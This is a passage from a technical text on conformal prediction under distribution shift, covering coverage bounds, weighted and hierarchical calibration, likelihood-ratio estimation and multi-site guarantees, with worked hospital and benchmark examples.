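1. Exactly k of the n + 1 scores are among the k smallest. The chances of being among them, averaged over all positions in the list, therefore come to k/(n+1).
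2. Swapping puts the i-th calibration score last. The chance that the last score is among the k smallest can differ between S and Sⁱ by at most d(S, Sⁱ).
3. The new score's own chance is therefore at least k/(n+1) minus the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. Since k/(n+1) is at least 1 − α, the bound follows.

If the cases are independent, each distance is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the distribution of one calibration score and that of the new score. In the normal example, D is 0.38 at the harder site, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 62 points. It therefore guarantees only 28 per cent coverage, while actual coverage is 61 per cent.

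*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* gives a tighter limit when all the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution. Coverage then falls by at most the largest difference between the two cumulative score distributions. In the example this difference is 38 points, so the guaranteed coverage is 52 per cent.

Both limits are the same for the easier site, where coverage rises. The distance measures how much the scores have changed, but not whether they have become better or worse. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance which will happen.

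The bound also explains why a large shift can be harmless. A new hospital might print its logo on every scan, which would make its images easy to tell apart from the old ones. If the logo doesn't affect the model's scores, coverage stays the same. This may be why Lee's shift tests could not separate the failed tasks from the robust ones.

However, a hospital cannot calculate its own loss from the bound, because D depends on the scores of the true labels at the new site. Computing those scores requires the labels, and a hospital with enough labels could recalibrate instead.

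The bound is more useful when the user knows which calibration cases most resemble the new one. The user can then give each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, with the new case given weight 1. The loss is at most the weighted sum of the distances, divided by the total weight. Barber and colleagues, who proposed this weighting, tested it on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. With the records in time order, unweighted prediction covered 85.2 per cent of outcomes, and giving more weight to recent records raised this to 89.0 per cent. Shuffling the records, which restores exchangeability, raised unweighted coverage to 89.9 per cent.

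Weights help much less at a new hospital if all the calibration cases are equally unlike its patients. The threshold is finite only if the calibration cases have at least 1 − α of the total weight. At α = 0.1, lowering their weights can therefore reduce the bound on the loss by at most a tenth before the threshold becomes infinite. Setting every calibration weight to zero makes the bound zero, but the threshold is then infinite.

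### Why no rule can work at every site

A cleverer rule cannot escape this problem without more information. The argument has three premises:

1. The rule can use any number of labelled cases from earlier sites and any number of unlabelled inputs from the new site.
2. It answers some share a of the new site's inputs, with a greater than zero.
3. The labels at the new site may be anything. No assumption connects them to the inputs or to the labels at earlier sites.

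Premise 3 allows a second site that has the same inputs as the new site, but where the true label of every answered input differs from the rule's answer. The rule receives the same information at both sites, so it gives the same answers, and at the second site all of them are wrong. Its joint error there is a and its selective risk is 100 per cent.

A rule that promises a joint error of at most 5 per cent at every possible site can therefore answer at most 5 per cent of inputs. If it promises a selective risk of at most 5 per cent, it cannot answer any. A promise of 95 per cent coverage requires at least 95 per cent of its sets to contain every label. (Choosing answers at random changes the numbers slightly, because some guesses will be right by luck, but with two labels the worst-case selective risk is still at least 50 per cent.)

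No real hospital has labels chosen to defeat the system, but relying on this fact rejects premise 3, because it assumes something about how the sites are related. The guarantee is then only as reliable as that assumption.

The conclusion also holds for ordinary hospitals. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients at the old hospital have a disease. A test is positive for 160 of them and for 80 of the 800 healthy patients. The system answers "healthy" when the test is negative and abstains when it is positive. It gets 40 of its 760 answers wrong, a selective risk of about 5 per cent.

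At a new hospital, 450 of every 1,000 tests are positive. If the change is label shift, the test still detects 80 per cent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy ones, so 500 patients must be ill. The test misses 100 of them, so 100 of the system's 550 answers, or 18 per cent, are wrong. If the change is covariate shift, a patient with a negative test has the same chance of being ill as before, so the selective risk is still about 5 per cent. Both explanations fit the unlabelled results exactly, so more tests without diagnoses would not show which is correct.

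*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this result. The full distribution of inputs and labels at the old site, together with the full distribution of inputs at the new one, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site. This also requires assumptions strong enough to determine the probability of each label given each input at the new site. Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

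Identifying the type of shift may not be enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility results for the related problem of learning a classifier for a new site. Even under covariate shift with similar inputs at the two sites, learning is not guaranteed to succeed. Some classifier of the kind being considered must also have low error at both sites.

### What can restore a guarantee

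A guarantee at a new site therefore requires labels from that site, an assumption about how the sites are related, or abstaining on almost every case. The main fixes differ in which of these they use.

If only the inputs or only the prevalence of the labels has changed, the analyst can reweight the old calibration cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how common each kind of case is at the new site relative to the old ones. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, the analyst can calibrate on whole hospitals instead of individual patients, though the resulting guarantee holds only on average across hospitals. If the analyst can assume a limit on how far the new site differs from the old ones, they can raise the threshold enough for the worst case within that limit.

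Labels from the site reduce the need for such assumptions. A hospital can collect a labelled pilot sample before it switches the system on, or adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive.

With any of these repairs, the model can still end up abstaining on nearly every case. When Lee updated the threshold after each outcome on the sales-group task, coverage rose by 71.8 points, but the average prediction set grew to include 74 to 89 per cent of the 459 possible labels.

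## Adjusting the threshold with unlabelled data from the site

A new hospital has scans and patient records long before it has confirmed diagnoses. These unlabelled inputs show how its mix of patients differs from the mix in the calibration data. If that is the only difference (covariate shift), these inputs can be enough to correct the threshold.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proposed weighted conformal prediction. It gives each calibration case a weight w equal to its likelihood ratio, so inputs that are more common at the new site count for more. The threshold for a new input x is then found as follows:

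1. Score the calibration cases as before and compute their weights w₁, …, wₙ.
2. Compute the weight w(x) of the new input, and let W be the sum of all n + 1 weights.
3. Give each calibration score the share wᵢ/W, and place the new input's own share, w(x)/W, at infinity.
4. Go up the scores from the smallest, adding their shares, and take as q the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α. If the total never reaches 1 − α, q is infinite.

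With equal weights this is the ordinary recipe. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so only their relative sizes matter.

In the earlier example, a third of the patients at one hospital are over 70, compared with four in five at the new one. An older patient gets a weight of 0.8/(1/3) = 2.4 and a younger one 0.2/(2/3) = 0.3, so a missed diagnosis in an older calibration patient counts eight times as much as one in a younger patient. If the calibration set has 33 older and 66 younger patients, their weights add up to 99. For a new older patient, W is 99 + 2.4 = 101.4. The weights of the new patient and the calibration cases above q can add up to at most a tenth of W, or 10.14, which leaves 7.74 for the calibration cases. That allows, for example, three older patients and one younger one to score above q, or 25 younger ones. The ordinary recipe allows nine patients of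 any age.

The proof changes only the line of the counting argument that used exchangeability:

1. Suppose someone shows us all n + 1 cases with their true labels but hides which one is new.
2. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, case i is the new one with probability wᵢ/W, because the new case comes from a distribution in which inputs like it are wᵢ times more common.
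3. The new score is therefore a weighted draw from the n + 1 scores, and it is at or below their weighted (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
4. The system doesn't know the new score, so it puts that share at infinity instead. This can only raise q, so coverage is still at least 1 − α.

The same weights work for conformal risk control. The rule is then to choose the smallest λ for which (weighted calibration loss + w(x)B) / W is at most α.

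Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise from NASA, each with five input variables such as frequency and angle of attack. They fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data and calibrated on another quarter. To create a shift, they drew test cases from the remaining half with probabilities that depended on two of the inputs. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

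| Calibration | Test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true likelihood ratios | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated likelihood ratios | Shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the coverage, even with estimated ratios. However, the experiment made this easier by using only five input variables and drawing the test cases so that covariate shift was the only kind of shift. Data from a real hospital would have more variables and could also shift in other ways.

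### When the threshold becomes infinite

The calibration scores hold a total share of 1 − w(x)/W. If w(x)/W exceeds α, they can never reach 1 − α, so q is infinite and the system must abstain. In terms of the calibration weights, this happens when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (w₁ + … + wₙ).

With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 99/9 = 11. The table shows how the threshold rises as a new case's weight approaches this limit.

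| Weight of the new input | Share at infinity | Threshold q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90th smallest score |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest score |
| 10 | 9.2% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 11 | 10% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 12 | 10.8% | infinite |

If all the weights are 1, the condition becomes n < 1/α − 1, the same minimum calibration size as before.

Abstaining is sensible for a single odd input. A weight of 12 means that the calibration data contain few cases like this one, so they provide little evidence of how often the model gets such cases wrong. If only 1 per cent of the new site's inputs have weights this high, the system abstains on those and works normally on the rest.

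The outcome is very different if most of the site's inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose 95 per cent of them are of a type that makes up only 1.9 per cent of the calibration data, which is 50 times rarer. A calibration set of 99 would typically contain two cases of this type, with a combined weight of 100, and 97 other cases with a combined weight of about 5. A new input of this type then has a share of 50/155, or 32 per cent, so the system abstains on every such input, which means 95 per cent of all inputs. The threshold becomes finite only when the calibration set includes nine cases of the unfamiliar type, which takes about 470 cases in all. In effect, the nine-case minimum applies again, but only cases that resemble the hospital's own patients count towards it.

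Some of this abstention is more cautious than the guarantee requires, because an infinite q makes the set certain to contain the true label. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, analyses a randomised rule that removes this excess and gives coverage of exactly 1 − α when the ratios are known. With 99 calibration weights of 1, a new input of weight 12 would get an infinite threshold only 7.5 per cent of the time, and one of weight 50 about 70 per cent of the time. But the extra answers depend on a random draw rather than on evidence about the patient, which would be hard to defend in a hospital.

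Li also proves that the score that gives the smallest sets on average does not depend on the likelihood ratio. The best score is the inverse of the true probability density of each outcome given the input, whatever the new site's mix of inputs. The ratio matters only for calibration, so a designer who knows it cannot avoid the harm from the shift by building the ratio into the score.

The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that any input that can occur at the new site must be possible at the old one. If a new scanner produces images that the old one never could, their likelihood ratio is infinite. The coverage guarantee still holds if the system detects these images, abstains on all of them and uses the weighted threshold for the rest. If they make up 60 per cent of the site's images, the system abstains on at least 60 per cent. Giving them a large finite weight could allow the system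 to answer, but the theorem would no longer apply to those answers.

### Effective sample size

Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because a few heavy cases can determine it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size equals n when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one case has nearly all the weight. For the 33 older and 66 younger patients it is 99²/196 = 50, which is equivalent to losing half of the calibration set. For the site where 95 per cent of inputs were unfamiliar, it is about 2.

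This formula is a rule of thumb, but it worked well in the aerofoil experiment. Coverage varied more between splits with weighting than without it. Tibshirani and colleagues saw almost the same spread as with weighting when they ran ordinary calibration on unshifted data and reduced the number of cases to the effective sample size.

The formula for effective sample size leaves out the new input's own weight, so it cannot show which inputs will get an infinite threshold. At α = 0.1, an effective sample size of 50 is enough for a finite threshold on typical inputs, but an input whose weight is greater than a ninth of the total calibration weight will still get an infinite one.

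### How many cases a dependable threshold needs

The weighted guarantee, like the unweighted one, is only marginal. Pournaderi studies how many cases are needed to bound the error of the deployed threshold for most samples. As before, the user aims for an error rate γ below α, and the threshold is infinite if γ reaches α.

Suppose no likelihood ratio exceeds some bound B. The general inequality from the unshifted case becomes

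chance that the error exceeds its nominal level by more than γ ≤ e^(−2nγ²/B²).

The number of cases needed therefore grows in proportion to B². Pournaderi also derives a sharper bound from Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for errors being rare when α is small. With this bound, the number grows only in proportion to B. For α = 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Pournaderi gives the minimum sizes for B = 4, and the same formulas give the other two rows.

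| Largest likelihood ratio | Cases needed, general inequality | Cases needed, Bernstein's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 600 | 270 |
| 4 | 9,600 | 1,100 |
| 21 | 264,000 | 5,700 |

These sizes are just large enough to make the threshold finite. The threshold is then at or near the largest calibration score, so a useful answer rate requires more data.

Even the sharper bound can be far too pessimistic. Pournaderi's main example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration population but about 1 per cent of the new one. The likelihood ratio is 21 for this subgroup and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound based on the largest ratio reduces 2,000 calibration cases to an effective 95, although 99 per cent of the new site's patients are as well represented as before.

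Pournaderi replaces the largest ratio with an average. The threshold is meant to miss 5 per cent of the new population, and in the worst case these are the 5 per cent with the highest ratios. The average ratio in that group is 5.2, so 2,000 cases are equivalent to about 385. By this calculation, a finite threshold requires about 670 cases instead of 5,700.

The same example shows the weakness of rejection sampling, an earlier method by Park and colleagues that Pournaderi uses for comparison. It keeps each calibration case with probability w/B and discards the rest. The remaining cases are a random sample from the new site's distribution, so an exact binomial calculation can set the threshold. But the method keeps only one case in B on average, even when few inputs have a high ratio. Two analysts with the same data can also get different thresholds, because they discard different cases.

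With B = 21, rejection sampling keeps about 95 of 2,000 cases. For a 1 per cent chance of failure at α = 0.05, the method needs at least 90 cases, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. In Pournaderi's simulations, the method returned an infinite threshold for 27 per cent of calibration samples, which is about how often chance would leave fewer than 90 cases. With B = 51, it keeps about 39 cases, and the threshold was infinite for most samples even when Pournaderi allowed a 5 per cent chance of failure.

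Neither method is always better. The simulations involved predicting a number, so a more cautious method gives wider intervals. With 2,000 cases, B = 21 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the better of Pournaderi's two weighted thresholds made the intervals 19 per cent wider than a weighted threshold with no safety margin did, while rejection sampling made them 37 per cent wider. In a different simulation, where high ratios were common at the new site and the largest was about 4, rejection sampling gave the narrower intervals (10 per cent wider, compared with 13 per cent).

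Capping the ratios helps both methods. If the analyst in the subgroup example lowers every ratio above 1 to exactly 1, the subgroup's extra patients are ignored. They make up 1 per cent of the new population, so aiming for an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 5 leaves enough allowance for errors on all of them. With 2,000 cases, capping cut the extra width for rejection sampling from 37 to 12 per cent. It works here because few patients have high ratios. At the site where 95 per cent of inputs were unfamiliar, the allowance would be much larger than α, and the threshold would be infinite again.

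### Estimating the likelihood ratio

In practice the ratios are unknown. A standard way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the new site, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), so an input with p = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. This requires inputs from the new site but no diagnoses.

The quality of the estimate depends on the classifier. In the aerofoil experiment, logistic regression had the right form for the shift and gave stable intervals. A random forest gave the same average coverage, but its intervals were sometimes much longer. It also gave about 2 per cent of inputs a probability of 1 of coming from the new site. This would have made their weights infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

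That limit does not help if the sites are easy to tell apart. In the earlier example of the hospital that prints its logo on every scan, the classifier gives every old scan a probability of 0.01 and every new one 0.99, so the weights are 1/99 and 99. With 99 calibration cases, a new scan's share at infinity is 99/(99 + 1), or 99 per cent, and the system abstains on everything. The threshold would be finite only with more than 88,000 calibration cases. Yet the original threshold would have worked well, because the weights measure how different the inputs are, whether or not the difference affects the model's predictions.

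Similarly, only some errors in the weights matter. Under a bound by Lei and Candès, which Pournaderi cites, estimated weights reduce marginal coverage by at most half their average absolute error. The actual loss can be much smaller because errors unrelated to the score cancel out. In a simulation with five input variables, Pournaderi estimated the ratios by logistic regression on 250 inputs from each site. The bound allowed a loss of up to 5.8 percentage points, but the measured loss was about 0.3 points.

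A poor estimate can still make a system useless. In the same simulation, a kernel density estimate (a smoothed count of nearby inputs) also lowered coverage by only about 0.3 points, but its largest estimated ratio was about 36, while the true maximum was about 4. The safety margin based on the estimated maximum was 0.196, which exceeded the target error of 0.1, so the threshold was infinite.

Checking against the same data cannot reveal how much coverage was lost to a wrong estimate of the ratio, because the observed data would look the same whether the estimated ratio or some other one described the new site. Pournaderi shows that an analyst who can give a lower and an upper limit for each ratio can keep the guarantee by using the lower limit for cases at or below the threshold and the upper limit for those above it. The resulting threshold is higher.

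Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio for each input. They learn a threshold function h(x), which gives every input its own cutoff, by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is a standard quantile-regression loss on the labelled calibration cases. The second pulls a multiple of h towards the likelihood ratio r:

average of (βh)² over old inputs − 2 × average of βh over new inputs.

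Up to a constant, this is the average squared distance between βh and r over the old inputs. It can be computed without knowing r, because the average of r × h over the old inputs equals the average of h over the new ones. The method therefore needs to estimate only a few averages, which for images is much easier than estimating a ratio at every point.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, coverage at the new site is correct if r is in the class of functions from which h is chosen. Finite data add a further error, which they bound. They report better results than earlier methods on a dataset of crime rates and one of cell images. However, this method has no share at infinity, so nothing forces it to abstain on an input unlike any in the calibration data. Whether it abstains on such an input depends on how h extrapolates.

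### Mixtures of known groups

Estimating ratios is much easier when the sites differ only in their proportions of a few known groups. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants prediction intervals from another hospital's data but will not share a sensitive yes-or-no attribute of each patient, only the fraction of its patients who have it. This fraction is enough to calculate the weights if patients with the same value of the attribute are alike at both hospitals. If 20 per cent of patients in the other hospital's data have the attribute, compared with 50 per cent at the first hospital, those patients get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the rest get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

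If every group makes up at least a tenth of the calibration cases, no group's weight can exceed 10, so 99 cases always give a finite threshold at α = 0.1. The hospital's logo no longer affects the weights, because they depend only on the group.

If the new site's mixture is unknown, the analyst can often estimate it. In the earlier disease test, where the groups are the labels themselves, the analyst could estimate from the share of positive results that half of the new hospital's patients were ill, against 20 per cent at the old one. This again gives weights of 2.5 for ill patients and 0.625 for healthy ones. The general theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues allows weights that depend on the label. The new patient's label is unknown, so the system tries each possible label in turn, using the weight for that label.

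This requires the groups to behave the same way at both sites. If the test gives more false positives at the new hospital, or if the new hospital has a third group of patients that the old one lacked, the calculation will still give an answer, but a wrong one, and the error cannot be detected from the unlabelled results.

### Weighting for language models

Text has no short list of groups or input variables, so a classifier can often tell two collections of questions apart almost perfectly. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in weighted conformal prediction, this makes the new question's weight far larger than the calibration weights, so the prediction set grows to include every possible answer.

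Their method converts each question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. It trains the classifier on these embeddings and weights the calibration questions as usual. It then replaces the new question's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. All questions from the new domain therefore share one threshold, and no single question can make it infinite.

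Lin and colleagues show that, for an effective sample size m, the share at infinity is at least 1/(m + 1) and at most 1/(√m + 1). At α = 0.1, the threshold is therefore infinite if m is below 9 and finite if m is at least 81. For values of m in between, whether the threshold is finite depends on how the weights are spread.

They tested 16 open language models on a six-option version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Under standard calibration, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The new method raised the median coverage for every model, with the largest gains on the pairs where standard calibration had done worst. The prediction sets grew modestly,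 and some pairs still had coverage below 90 per cent.

Smaller replacement weights risked low coverage when the subjects were very different. Weights of two or five times the largest calibration weight barely improved coverage, but made the sets grow quickly towards including all six answers. Lin and colleagues compared their method only with standard calibration, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary weighting would have included every answer, or how much coverage the replacement gave up.

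The guarantee is also weaker. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of distances between score distributions, as in the bound by Barber and colleagues. The loss is small if the model's scores behave similarly on questions with similar embeddings, but checking that requires answers from the new domain.

Contrary to what Lin and colleagues write, their method with its default setting does not become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, which would indicate a large shift. If every calibration weight is 0.01, the replacement weight is also 0.01, and the constant cancels, leaving the ordinary unweighted threshold. The method can correct for a new domain that resembles some calibration questions more than others, but it leaves the threshold unchanged if the domain is equally unlike all of them. With ordinary weighting, the system would abstain on every question in that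 case.

### Using the model's own confidence

Other methods use the model's confidence at the new site instead of the likelihood ratio. Many models are less confident on unfamiliar inputs, where they also make more mistakes, so a drop in confidence suggests that the threshold should rise. These methods would handle the hospital logo correctly, because it would not change the threshold unless it changed the model's probabilities.

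Yilmaz and Heckel's quantile matching compares the distributions of confidence at the two sites. Suppose α = 0.1, and a tenth of inputs at the new site have a confidence below 0.55. If only 4 per cent of calibration inputs are below 0.55, the analyst recalibrates with α = 0.04. With 99 calibration cases, q moves from the 90th smallest score to the 96th. If fewer than 1 per cent of calibration inputs were below 0.55, the new α would be too small for 99 cases and the threshold would be infinite. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the method works, but only for one model of shift.

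Entropy scaling adjusts the threshold q according to how spread out the model's probabilities are over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A simple version multiplies q by the ratio of the average entropy at the new site to that at the old one. Suppose a two-label model typically gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the old site and 0.7 and 0.3 at the new one. Entropy is then 1.88 times higher, so a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.75. A label now enters the set if its probability is at least 0.25, so a typical case at the new site gets both labels and the system abstains. The direction of the change is reasonable, but its size may be wrong, because coverage does not have to fall proportionally as entropy rises.

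Pseudo-labelling recalibrates on the model's best guesses at the new site as if they were true labels. This fails when there are only two possible labels. The best guess always has a probability of at least 0.5, so its score is at most 0.5, and so is any finite threshold. A second label could then enter the prediction set only in an exact tie. As a result, abstentions due to two plausible labels almost never occur, and the system's coverage cannot be much higher than the model's accuracy.

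A better version draws each pseudo-label at random according to the model's probabilities. It then counts a guess with a probability of 0.7 as wrong 30 per cent of the time. This gives the right threshold if the model's probabilities are accurate at the new site, so that 70 per cent of guesses with a probability of 0.7 are correct there.

All of these methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a two-label model gives its best guess a probability of 0.95 on every input at two new sites, but is right 95 per cent of the time at one and 60 per cent at the other. Any method that uses only the model's confidence must set the same threshold at both sites. With randomly drawn pseudo-labels and α = 0.1, q is 0.05 given enough inputs, so the system answers every case at both sites. Its joint error is 5 per cent at the first and 40 per cent at the second.

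Lee's supply-chain models had this problem on the three tasks where coverage fell most, so a method that relied on their confidence could have lowered the threshold when it should have raised it.

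## Calibrating across whole sites

A developer who has labelled data from several earlier sites can assume that the new site differs from them in the same way that they differ from each other. The developer then doesn't have to specify how the new site differs, and can set the threshold to allow for the variation among the earlier sites.

### Exchangeable sites instead of exchangeable cases

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, described data of this kind as two layers of random draws. Each site's distribution is a draw from a population of distributions, and each case at the site is a draw from that site's distribution. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, replaced this model with a weaker assumption called hierarchical exchangeability. It has two parts:

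- Reordering the sites, including the new one, leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
- Reordering the cases within any one site also leaves it unchanged.

Cases from different sites may not be exchangeable. Two patients at the same hospital share a scanner and doctors, so their scores tend to be closer than those of patients at different hospitals.

Pooling all the cases and applying the ordinary recipe ignores this similarity. In an extreme example, ten hospitals supply 1,000 cases each, and all the cases at any one hospital have the same score. At α = 0.01, the recipe takes the 9,901st smallest of the 10,000 scores, which is the score of the highest-scoring hospital. An eleventh hospital has a 1/11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, and if it does, the system misses the true label for every patient there. The average error rate is 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, because the 10,000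 cases contain only ten independent pieces of information. Scores vary within real hospitals, so the error is usually smaller, but it has the same cause.

### A guarantee for one case from a new site

Hierarchical conformal prediction, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives every site the same influence, however many cases it has. With K calibration sites, none of which the developer used to train the model, it works as follows:

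1. Give each calibration site a share of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its cases.
2. Place the remaining 1/(K+1), which belongs to the new site, at infinity.
3. Find q as in weighted conformal prediction, by adding up the shares from the smallest score until they reach 1 − α.

The prediction set for one case from a new site is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The proof works like the one for weighted conformal prediction, because the new case is equivalent to a weighted draw that picks one of the K + 1 sites at random and then a case within it.

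The share at infinity also sets a minimum number of sites. The calibration scores hold a total share of K/(K+1), so q is finite only if K is at least 1/α − 1. The same formula gives the minimum number of cases in ordinary calibration. Just above the minimum number of sites, the threshold is finite but very high, as the table shows for α = 0.1. The last column gives the share of cases at the calibration sites that can score above q, with every site weighted equally.

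| Calibration sites | Share at infinity | Cases that can score above q |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1% | threshold infinite |
| 9 | 10% | none |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 49 | 2% | 8.2% |
| 99 | 1% | 9.1% |

A developer with ten calibration sites and a target error of 10 per cent must use a threshold that misses only 1 per cent of the cases at those sites. Adding patients from the same ten hospitals would not change this requirement.

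Dunn and colleagues had earlier proposed several ways to set the threshold, which show the drawbacks of avoiding the share at infinity. One is to draw a single case at random from each site and run ordinary calibration on those cases, which are exchangeable. This discards most of the data, so the threshold depends heavily on which cases are drawn. Repeating the draw many times and combining the results is more stable, and Lee and colleagues show that it approximates their own method.

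Another option, CDF pooling, drops the share at infinity and averages the score distributions of the calibration sites. It always gives a finite threshold, even with one site, but Dunn and colleagues proved only that its coverage approaches the target as the number of sites grows. Lee and colleagues later proved that coverage is at least 1 − α − (1 − α)/(K+1) for any number of sites K. At α = 0.1, this guarantees 82 per cent coverage with ten sites and 45 per cent with one.

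Dunn and colleagues also considered "double conformal", which takes a quantile within each site and then a quantile across sites, both at α/2. Lee and colleagues compared these methods with their own on simulated data, using half of the sites for calibration and a coverage target of 80 per cent. The outcome was numeric, so a higher threshold gives a wider interval.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration sites | Width | Coverage, 50 calibration sites | Width |
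|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| CDF pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| One case per site | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

With 50 sites, the share at infinity has little effect, and hierarchical conformal prediction gives intervals only 4 per cent wider than CDF pooling does. With ten sites, its intervals are 24 per cent wider.

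### A guarantee for most cases at most sites

A guarantee for one case averages over sites, so an error rate of 10 per cent could mean that the system misses a tenth of the true labels at every hospital, or all of them at one hospital in ten. A hospital that plans to use the system on thousands of patients needs to know which of these applies.

In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define a guarantee with two error levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction sets contain the true label for at least a fraction 1 − α of a new site's cases. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets omit the true label in more than 10% of cases at no more than one new site in twenty, on average.

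Their multi-environment split method takes a quantile within each site and then a quantile of those quantiles:

1. Divide the sites at random into two groups, and train the model on one of them.
2. At each of the m sites in the other group, score all n cases and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. This is the threshold the site would have chosen for itself.
3. Sort the m site thresholds and take the ⌈(m+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest as q.
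4. Use q for every case at the new site.

The proof applies the counting argument from ordinary calibration to site thresholds instead of scores. The new site has its own threshold, which is unknown because its labels are unknown. If the sites are exchangeable, this threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 thresholds, so it is at or below q with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, at least a fraction 1 − α of the site's cases score at or below q.

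This argument does not depend on the order or independence of cases within a site, so it applies even when a camera takes ten nearly identical photographs of the same deer. Hierarchical exchangeability may not hold in that case if the order of the photographs matters.

The one-case guarantee also implies a guarantee with two error levels. If the average error rate across sites is at most 0.01, at most a tenth of sites can have an error rate of 0.1 or more. Running hierarchical conformal prediction at 0.01 therefore achieves α = δ = 0.1, but it requires 99 calibration sites, while the split method requires nine.

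### The smallest usable number of sites

The position in step 3 must not exceed m, so a finite threshold requires

m ≥ 1/δ − 1.

That is 9 calibration sites at δ = 0.1, 19 at δ = 0.05 and 99 at δ = 0.01. If half the sites are used to train the model, the totals are 18, 38 and 198.

More cases per site cannot lower these numbers. Under exchangeability, the new site is the hardest of the m + 1 sites with probability 1/(m+1), and the other sites place no upper limit on how hard it can be. With eight calibration sites, this probability is 11 per cent, so any finite threshold could fail more often than δ = 0.1 allows, even if each site supplied a million labelled cases.

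Each site also needs at least nine cases for step 2 when α = 0.1. With exactly nine calibration sites and δ = 0.1, q is the largest of the nine site thresholds, so one site with too few cases makes q infinite for every site.

Like the guarantee for cases, this one is an average over calibration samples, which here are samples of sites. If the sites are drawn independently and their thresholds have no ties, a threshold set from nine sites at δ = 0.1 has a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) of failing at more than a fifth of future sites. As with cases, being 90 per cent sure that the threshold will fail at no more than a tenth of future sites takes at least 22 sites.

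### Using every site for both training and calibration

When there are few sites, setting half of them aside for training leaves very few for calibration. The jackknife method of Duchi and colleagues avoids this split by training one model per site on the data from all the other sites. Each model scores the cases at the site left out of its training, and these scores determine that site's threshold. The final threshold q is again the ⌈(m+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of the site thresholds, but m is now the total number of sites.

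The prediction for the new site must then use all m models. For a numerical outcome, the interval runs from the lowest prediction minus q to the highest prediction plus q. For a classifier, a label enters the set if any of the m models gives it a score of at most q. A system that answers only when the set contains a single label must therefore abstain if any model adds a second one, and each additional model is another chance for this to happen. Duchi and colleagues tried a less cautious way of combining the models, but it fell short of the target coverage in their experiments.

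The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the number of sites. The jackknife doubles the number of sites available for calibration, but it requires m rounds of training, and disagreement between the models enlarges the sets.

### Electrodes and camera traps

Duchi and colleagues tested both methods on measurements of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. Researchers had placed 15 electrodes in solutions with known dopamine concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar, and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages. The electrodes differ in construction and experimental conditions, so each one counts as a site, and each supplied about 20,000 measurements. In each of 100 repetitions, Duchi and colleagues drew five electrodes at random for training and calibration, and tested on the other ten.

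For any δ below 0.33, the split method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000, whatever the value of α, which is the numerical equivalent of abstaining on every case. Splitting the five electrodes in half leaves two or three for calibration, and by the formula above, two are too few for any δ below 1/3. Even at δ = 1/3, the guarantee can fail for one new electrode in three, despite about 100,000 labelled measurements. Both methods achieved their promised coverage, and the jackknife gave narrower intervals than the split method, as expected with so few sites.

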